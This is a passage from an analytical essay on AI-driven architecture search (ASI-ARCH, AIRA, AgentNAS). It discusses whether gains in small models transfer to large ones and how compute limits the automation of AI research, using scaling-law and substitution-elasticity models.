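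Loss varies much less between training runs than benchmark scores do. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model five times from different starting values and got a perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which is equivalent to about 0.003 in loss. At 340 million parameters, ASI-ARCH's 105 designs had losses 0.0075 to 0.077 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. Unless loss varied far more between runs of those models, luck cannot explain most of these gains.

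### The test at 1.3 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues trained their five chosen designs and three human ones with 1.3 billion parameters. They tested them on eight benchmarks that the search had used and six that it had not. Higher is better, except for perplexity:

| Design | Eight old benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 | Gain over DeltaNet | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
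| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | −0.58 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 0.34 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 0.97 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 0.75 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 0.57 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 0.44 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 0.07 | 16.26 |

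The main claim is that the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does (0.97 points compared with 0.34). Both gains are small and noisy, so their ratio is very unreliable. The five designs gained 0.56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. FusionGatedFIRNet is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, which is the lead we would expect for the luckiest of five equally good designs.

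Gated DeltaNet's result is a stronger reason for doubt. Gated DeltaNet is an established improvement on DeltaNet, and it scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet in ASI-ARCH's own test at 340 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, it scored 0.58 points lower. Most of that deficit comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet got 54.0% and DeltaNet 60.6%. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so DeltaNet did no better than always answering "yes" would. Without BoolQ, the gap would shrink to 0.12 points.

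*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also got a different ranking. It trained models with 600 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters, and Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba2 in mathematics, code and question answering at every size. In ASI-ARCH's table, Mamba2 is almost a point ahead. The difference might come from noise or from training settings that suited Gated DeltaNet badly. In either case, if an experiment can misplace a well-known design by this much, one run isn't enough to establish a gain of 0.97 points.

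### Evidence that the gains are real

Two of the results in the table do favor ASI-ARCH. Four of its five designs beat all three human designs on the average across all benchmarks, and all five had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than any of the human designs, though HierGateNet only just beat Mamba2. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity corresponds to a loss about 0.075 below DeltaNet's, a respectable improvement.

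The six new benchmarks are a fairer test than the eight old ones, because the search could not have selected designs for doing well on them. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points on the new benchmarks, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from overfitting to the old benchmarks, but overfitting may account for more than half of the gain on those benchmarks, given how much smaller the gain was on the new ones.

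They also ran the system twice more with a different language model, producing 120 results each time. The best fitness scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of a possible 3. This shows that the system works repeatedly, but it doesn't rule out that the top scores were due to luck. Even if all 120 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be quite similar from run to run. In the first of these runs, the best score also didn't improve between the 20th result and the 100th.

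To test whether the lessons applied to other architectures, patterns from the 105 designs were turned into general rules, which the system used to modify three other human designs at 340 million parameters. Average scores rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which started about two points behind the other two and finished level with them. The rules seem to contain good general advice on gating, which helps most when a design is missing it. They did much less for designs that people had already refined.

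### Slower models

The comparison gives every design the same number of training tokens, but ASI-ARCH's designs take longer to process them. DeltaNet trained on 5,063 tokens per second, while the five new designs trained on 3,426 to 4,168. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more tokens, which would have made up some of the difference. The new designs also needed 42% to 99% more memory and processed prompts at only 52% to 59% of DeltaNet's speed.

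Xu and colleagues describe this as competitive, and the new designs do process prompts about as fast as Mamba2. But speed is the main reason to use linear attention, and the search treated it mostly as a minimum requirement. The monitor allowed any design at least half as fast as DeltaNet, so there was little pressure against slow additions.

ASI-ARCH probably found designs that learn slightly more than DeltaNet from the same amount of text, but its results don't show that these designs learn more from the same amount of compute.

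### AIRA: arranging layers and writing new ones

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on AIRA-Compose, in which agents arrange existing kinds of layer, and AIRA-Design, in which agents write new attention mechanisms and training code.

In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to find good sequences of attention, feed-forward and Mamba layers. They tested candidates with millions of parameters and scaled up the best to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. The search produced 14 architectures, some using only the parts of an ordinary transformer and others also including Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters, the best architecture without Mamba layers beat that of Meta's Llama 3.2 by 2.4% on a set of standard tests, and the best with Mamba layers beat it by 3.8%.

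Llama 3.2 is a weak baseline because it is an ordinary transformer, and people had already found that mixing attention with Mamba layers works well, as in NVIDIA's Nemotron-2. According to Wizwand's *Question Answering and Reasoning on Downstream Average 0-shot*, the best AIRA model scored 60.5%, an approximation of Nemotron-2 scored 60.3%, and a mixture found by Composer, an earlier automated search method, scored 59.9%. The best AIRA design has two listed versions, and their scores of 60.5% and 60.2% differ by more than the lead over the Nemotron-2 approximation.

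AIRA-Compose therefore worked about as well as NVIDIA's engineers, in only 24 hours. But people first made the problem much easier. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes that humans defined the layer types, the range of possible designs and the tests. This is close to the older kind of architecture search, but with agents doing the searching.

The 20 agents in AIRA-Design had more freedom and did less well. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for handling long inputs, their best attention mechanisms came within 2.3% of the best human result at matching documents and 2.6% at classifying text. They were better at improving training code. In the five-minute contest based on Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, better than the best published score.

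### What the language model adds to conventional search

Unlike these projects, *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cleanly separates the language model's contribution from the benefit of trying many designs. In its system, AgentNAS, a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, first designs a network over as many as 160 trials. The model then divides its best design into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each one. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search tries combinations of these alternatives in up to 160 more trials.

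The tasks are small and include recognizing images, analyzing heart signals and predicting fluid flow. AgentNAS beat all the published results in the comparison on 11 of 17 tasks. The language model's first design alone did so on ten.

Jeong and colleagues also replaced the language model's design with a standard human-designed network and ran the rest of the system as before. The table shows the percentage test error on three tasks. Spherical uses images projected onto a sphere, CIFARTile uses images made of four smaller ones, and Chesseract involves predicting the result of a chess game from a single position.

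| Network | Spherical | CIFARTile | Chesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human network | 71.7 | 52.9 | 40.7 |
| Standard network after evolutionary search | 53.5 | 22.0 | 40.2 |
| Language model's design | 45.1 | 11.2 | 33.8 |
| Language model's design after evolutionary search | 38.7 | 8.5 | 31.4 |

The language model contributed most of the improvement. Given the same number of trials, its design beat the evolutionary search from the standard network on all three tasks, and on four of the five tasks where both methods could run. The model also wrote the alternatives that the evolutionary search used. Random sampling from these alternatives worked about as well as evolution, with each method winning on three of six tasks. On CIFARTile, random sampling from the model's alternatives had an error of 11.3% after 160 trials, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 trials when sampling from a search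 space designed by people.

This agrees with the main lesson of the older research, that a good set of options matters more than a clever way to search them. People used to supply those options, and now a language model can. Weaker models still have trouble supplying them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both designed good networks but sometimes wrote faulty alternatives for the slots.

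Conventional search gave a smaller and less reliable benefit. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The evolutionary search significantly improved the language model's design on the three tasks in the table, by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 points. On the other three, the average result got slightly worse. The repeats also show that a single run's winning result can be partly luck. The 38.7% error on Spherical was among the best of the ten results, which averaged 45.2%. On the Language task, AgentNAS's winning error was 0.49%, but its average across the repeats was 2.10%, just behind the best published result of 2.08%.

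Most of the gain came from the architecture. The error on CIFARTile fell from 69.6% to 57.2% when the language model could change only the training recipe of its first network, and to 11.2% when it could also change the architecture. Architecture mattered more than the training recipe on five of the six tasks. But every trial had to fit on one old graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and none of the tasks involved training a language model. Thousands of people have spent years refining transformers, so an agent probably has much less room to make such large improvements to them.

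### New principles or new combinations?

The agents have mostly combined known ideas in new ways. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origins of the ideas in all 1,773 ASI-ARCH designs. It attributed 51.7% to the notes from human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. In the 105 successful designs, it classed only 6.6% of the ideas as original. These percentages are rough, since a language model may mistake an idea from its training data for a new one. But they are consistent with the successful designs, which relied on gates and convolutions, both long familiar, and rarely used exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

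FusionGatedFIRNet is typical. It runs several known operations in parallel, including short convolutions and DeltaNet's table. Other designs of this kind divide a fixed total weight among the branches, so giving more to one leaves less for the rest. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each branch an independent gate, so the model can use both nearby and distant information fully at the same time. It also lets each part of the table fade at its own rate. The design is sensible, but unlike attention and the delta rule, it doesn't introduce a new way for a network to store or retrieve information.

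The same is true of the other systems. HMamba, one of Genesys's designs, stacks two levels of Mamba2, and AIRA-Compose rearranges layers that people gave it. For the chess task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece. That is a good idea for chess, but specialized branches are not new.

Human researchers also combine known ideas, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. Gated DeltaNet, for example, combines the delta rule with the kind of memory decay used in Mamba2. But Gated DeltaNet has worked well in large models, while the largest tests of agents' designs covered here used 1.3 billion parameters for ASI-ARCH and 3 billion for AIRA.

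The experiments may also have discouraged deeper inventions. ASI-ARCH gave its agents notes from human papers before every proposal, required each new layer to fit into DeltaNet's existing code, and stopped any design that ran at less than half DeltaNet's speed. A new operation often runs slowly at first because nobody has yet written a fast version for the chips. Cheng and colleagues describe a related limitation of Genesys, which could not include hardware-specific speed improvements. Attention has benefited from years of such optimization, so a promising replacement could easily lose to it in a short trial.

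ASI-ARCH's main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its failure to find a new principle is poor evidence about what current models could do with the same budget. It is better evidence that a new principle would be hard to recognize in trials this small and noisy, even if an agent proposed one.

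## Do improvements found in small models hold in large ones?

Some improvements carry over from small models to large ones, but a small trial often can't show which ones will. Most published changes to the transformer bring no clear benefit when other researchers retest them. When a change does help, the benefit may shrink or grow as the model gets bigger, and sometimes the larger model fails to train. This problem affects almost everything AI agents find, since Genesys tested its designs on models of up to 350 million parameters and ASI-ARCH on models of up to 1.3 billion.

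### Two curves that cross

When researchers train larger and larger models with the same recipe, increasing the data along with the model, the loss usually follows a smooth curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word. The remaining term is the reducible loss. A sets its level, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

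The exponent α is small for language models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20), and a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

An improvement that lowers only A saves the same share of compute at every size, so one trial is enough to measure it. An improvement that raises α is scale-dependent, because it saves more as compute grows. It can even start out worse. Suppose recipe 1 has a reducible loss of x^(−0.05), where x is the compute relative to a small trial, and recipe 2 has a reducible loss of 1.02 × x^(−0.055):

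| Compute relative to the trial | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Compute recipe 1 needs to match recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 0.67 times as much |
| 52 | 0.821 | 0.821 | the same |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.698 | 1.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.477 | 2.7 times |

Recipe 2 looks 2% worse in the trial. The two recipes perform equally where x^0.005 = 1.02, at about 52 times the trial's compute. At a million times the trial's compute, recipe 2 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.7. That is the scale of a frontier run if the trial is a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. An automated loop that keeps only changes that improve the score in small trials would discard recipe 2.

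### The transformer's growing lead

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They started with a small transformer and undid well-known improvements one at a time, including those to the activation function, normalization and optimizer. Most had made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

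They then trained models of several sizes and fitted curves to the results. The comparison included a modern transformer, a transformer with most of the later improvements removed, and an LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. With E set to 1.9, the fits were:

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
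| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the data 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after their model. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the older rule uses 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much at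 1.3 × 10^22, and around 100 times as much at 10^26. Kaplan and colleagues had derived their rule from scaling curves, and it was wrong partly because the models they used to fit those curves were too small.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, better use of data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and better use of data, account for 88% of the total.

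These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and the 2023 level is about 60,000 times higher. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two main exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. People have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

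The paper treats the improvements made to the transformer since 2017 as independent of scale, because the original and modern versions have nearly the same exponent. But the exponents differ by 0.004, almost as much as in the example of the crossing recipes. Taken at face value, that difference would make the modern version's advantage grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Small tuning errors could produce a difference of that size, so the experiment can't show whether it is real.

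The gain from mixture of experts probably depends on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One of them, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), predicted the gain from a fitted curve and then trained a 17.5-billion-parameter model that, as predicted, used less than a seventh of the compute of a conventional equivalent.

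Rates of progress are hard to interpret when the benefit of an improvement depends on model size. A series of ever-larger transformers with the same design appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with a conventional transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more at larger sizes. This possibility also affects arguments about runaway progress.

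### Data helps small models most

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), separated data from model design in a different way. They took a public model recipe and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered copies of much of the web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable across data sets.

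At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so an agent could probably work on them separately. The modest gain from model recipes fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues, since GPT-2 was already a transformer.

Patel and Han argue that architecture research was important mainly because it made larger runs possible, by preventing failures that appear with more parameters, longer texts or more chips. An experiment with a ten-millionth of a frontier run's compute can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that better data helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text.

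Data filters that improve small models can make large ones worse, given enough training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The study then trained models of various sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, going through the text many times. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than with the raw text, however long it was trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw text overtook every filtered version after enough training, going from the worst choice to the best as compute increased.

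The curves do cross here, but for the full archive the crossing may require far more compute than current runs use. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and one of the filters, and estimated that the full 240 trillion tokens could become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a frontier run. Filtering therefore still makes sense for most developers, although how strict it should be depends on the compute available.

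Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could make this kind of progress, because they can try different data and measure the result. That seems right for small models. But an agent that relied only on small runs to decide how strictly to filter data would tend to filter too strictly for a large model.

### Most changes to the transformer fail a retest

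Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of published changes in one codebase and tested them on a model with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly minor adjustments, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, or methods originally developed in that codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 of the methods to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The study tested whether gains carry over to another codebase without a change in the model's scale.

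Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, added scale by training ten architectures with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. One was the Evolved Transformer, the product of an automated search. The table gives the loss on held-out text:

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 and 19 million parameters) | 2.47 | 2.45 |
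| Small (60 and 79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Base (223 and 218 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Large (738 million and 1.0 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| XL (2.9 and 2.2 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and worse at all the others. At the two largest sizes it also used more compute per step. Performer, an early form of linear attention, did worse at every size, and its loss fell by only 0.07 between the base and large sizes, half as much as the ordinary transformer's. No architecture in the comparison improved faster with compute than the ordinary transformer, though some beat it at particular sizes.

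Later inventions haven't done much better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 more recent changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens of text. They repeated the baseline run with three random seeds to measure the noise and averaged accuracy over 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, but only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, still did after a correction for the number of tests. Softpick improved average accuracy by about 0.9 points. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three seeds. The changes that helped at 1.2 billion parameters and trained successfully at 3 billion ranked quite differently at the larger size.

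The settings weren't tuned separately for each change, so some of the failures may be due more to the shared settings than to the ideas. The tests still show that a good result at one size is weak evidence that a change will help at the next size up, even when the larger model has less than three times as many parameters.

A small rise in loss can also come with a large drop in ability. Replacing the usual attention calculation with one called Sigmoid Attention raised the loss by only 2.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 points. Most changes showed no such mismatch, and it appeared only with changes to how attention weighs tokens. Architecture agents often change this part of the model, so their designs need to be tested for ability as well as loss.

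### Was it the idea or the settings?

It can be hard to tell whether an improvement fades in larger models or is just poorly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with ten others, including Muon, which came from the NanoGPT speedrun. The best of them trained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many earlier papers had claimed a factor of two, but changing the learning rate alone could double the speed of a common AdamW baseline.

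Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when two settings, learning rate and weight decay, changed correctly with model size. When the settings scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared. The two studies also used different amounts of text. The factor of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount, so heavy training may explain part of the decline. But Qiu and colleagues reproduced the decline by changing only how the settings scale, so poor settings are a plausible explanation for much of it.

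Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers can change several times late in training, as the learning rate falls. An automated search that stops unpromising runs early, like the one Jain and colleagues used, may therefore stop the run that would have finished best.

### Several sizes instead of one

The obvious remedy is to test every promising change at several sizes and look at the trend. In the two-recipe example, recipe 2 would have trailed by 4.4% with a hundredth of the trial's compute and by 3.2% with a tenth, compared with 2.0% in the trial. The shrinking gap suggests that the curves will cross, and the two extra runs add only 11% to the compute used.

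Estimating where they cross is much harder. If each comparison has a typical error of half a percentage point, a line through the three results could put the crossing anywhere from about ten to nearly a thousand times the trial's compute. More runs and a wider range of sizes reduce the uncertainty but require more compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* used more than 300 trained models to make its successful prediction for mixture of experts.

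Tuning adds more runs. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately in six combinations of model size and data, because even similar optimizers needed quite different settings. An agent that tests hundreds of ideas doesn't have enough compute to tune them all this way. It would need to drop most of them after a single small trial, and would risk losing those that start slowly.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

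Tuning a frontier model's learning rate by trying ten values at full size is impractical. Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for working out the right value from a small model. It is based on how sums grow as a network gets wider.

A unit in a layer of width d adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with √d. Making the starting weights smaller, in proportion to 1/√d, keeps the sum steady. Training updates cancel much less, because the optimizer moves all the weights in a coordinated direction. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, so one step changes the sum by roughly d times the learning rate. The same learning rate can therefore suit a narrow network and make a wide one unstable. For these layers, μP divides the rate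 by the width:

learning rate at width d = rate at the small width × (small width / d)

If 0.008 works best at width 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at width 8,192.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced this way of transferring settings and used it to apply settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the search took about 7% as much compute as one pretraining run. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that researchers have since studied the method in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

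Scaling up changes more than a model's width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP carried the learning rate across widths, but longer runs still needed a lower rate, so it adds a separate rule for the length of training. Researchers disagree about whether settings also transfer between networks of different depths, as *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) explains. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that transfer also depends on gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, which the theory leaves out.

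The rule also depends on the optimizer. For Muon, the correct learning rate varies with the square root of the ratio of a matrix's outputs to its inputs, so for a square matrix it doesn't change with width. Qiu and colleagues point out that several large studies of Muon used Adam's rule or another incorrect shortcut. An agent that invents an optimizer therefore also has to work out how the optimizer's settings scale, or a good optimizer may seem to stop working in larger models.

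The main alternative is to find the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a curve to the results. Zhou, Xing and colleagues did this in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), using mixture-of-experts models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters. Their curve lowers the learning rate by about 14% when the model doubles in size and by 22% when the data doubles. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted rate produced better benchmark scores than an extended version of μP.

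This approach takes a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues considered seven learning rates at each of four sizes, with about 120 billion tokens per run. If they ran every combination, the search used roughly as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model once. A lab can reuse the curve for later models, but only if the architecture, optimizer and data stay similar, and an automated search is meant to change those.

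### Failures that appear only in large runs

A scaling curve describes runs that finish, so it doesn't predict whether a larger run will become unstable. Some of the most useful architectural changes are designed to prevent this instability. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) gives the example of QK norm. Attention compares tokens by multiplying queries with keys, and in large models the results can grow until training breaks down. QK norm limits the size of the queries and keys. It is vital for stable training at large scale but has little effect on a small model's loss, so a search that selects only for lower loss might miss it.

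Hyperconnections, which give the network several parallel channels for passing information between layers, have a similar problem. They are meant for models so large that a single channel becomes too narrow. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* describes them as highly effective in practice, especially in a refined form called mHC. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier form lowered accuracy by two points at 1.2 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model using it failed to train. These results would have been good grounds for rejecting the idea in an automated search, even though a better version turned out to be useful.

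The surest way to check whether an improvement holds is a larger run. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs took about 130 chip-hours at 1.2 billion parameters and about 1,150 at 3 billion, roughly nine times as many. HybridNorm's failures came within the first 3,500 steps, and a developer can stop such a run early and save the remaining compute. Other failures come late or keep returning, as they did in the K2 Team's largest run despite earlier tests on smaller models.

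## What would limit automated research on base models?

The most likely limit is compute for experiments. AI agents can do far more research work than a lab's staff, but they can't add chips, and small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. The length of training runs, the choice of experiments, data and engineering could also limit research, though several of these depend partly on compute. Researchers disagree mainly about how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the available data do little to settle the question.

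### Ten times the labor on the same chips

Ryan Greenblatt's model, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is a single line:

progress in algorithms = labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is what a lab spends on experiments. Both inputs are measured as multiples of today's amounts. If a lab's staff worked ten times as fast with the same chips, its algorithms would improve 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which would make progress 2.0 or 5.0 times as fast. He intends the formula for changes of less than about 30 times.

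In the main alternative, each input is of little use without the other:

progress in algorithms = 2 / (1/labor + 1/R&D compute)

With compute fixed at 1, ten times the labor gives 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.8 times the progress. Unlimited labor gives only twice.

Both formulas belong to a family economists use for any two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Greenblatt's model has σ = 1 and the alternative has σ = 0.5. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps progress. When the inputs have equal weight, the cap is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

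| Labor, with compute fixed | Greenblatt's model (σ = 1) | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 times | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 5.7 | 2 |

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of model. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. In his model that takes about 5.3 times the labor, but with σ = 0.5 no amount of labor would be enough.

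The models' predictions differ much only when labor grows far faster than compute, which hasn't happened yet. Greenblatt's best guess was that Anthropic's AI made its staff about 1.55 times as fast when the company announced Mythos Preview. For a speedup near that size, the predictions in the table range from 1.20 to 1.25, and nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell these predictions apart. Labs also keep buying chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If labor and compute both double, all of these models predict twice the progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion, so labor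 and compute may keep rising together.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with as much total compute as today's labs but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress than today's labs should expect a lab with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more.

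That doesn't quite follow, because losing researchers can hurt progress far more than gaining them helps. With σ = 0.5, a tenth of the labor cuts progress to 18% of today's level, while ten times the labor raises it only to 182%. Greenblatt and Lifland could reply that it would be an odd coincidence if today's labs were right at the point where extra labor stops being useful. But labs choose how much to spend on people and on chips, and a lab that balanced the two would end up near that point.

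### What labs buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from labs' past choices. They collected headcounts, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs bought far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace compute and there would be no ceiling.

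But researchers at a leading lab may need experiments close in size to the lab's best model, and the best models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that measures research compute in frontier-sized training runs. Each run became more expensive relative to wages, yet wages made up a falling share of spending. In this version, their estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments.

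The second estimate is based on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that this keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though experiments are one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to separate. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. Better figures may become available, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute.

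Estimates from economics don't settle the question either. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, collected some in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* They imply that σ is between about 0.45 and 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 1.8 and roughly 100 times today's pace. Some forecasters just assume an extreme case. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives progress in algorithms, so labor makes no difference.

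AI researchers also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this compute as a possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and for training. If a lab has a fixed number of chips, running more agents leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

### Can progress feed on itself?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away on fixed hardware depends largely on a number called r:

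r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

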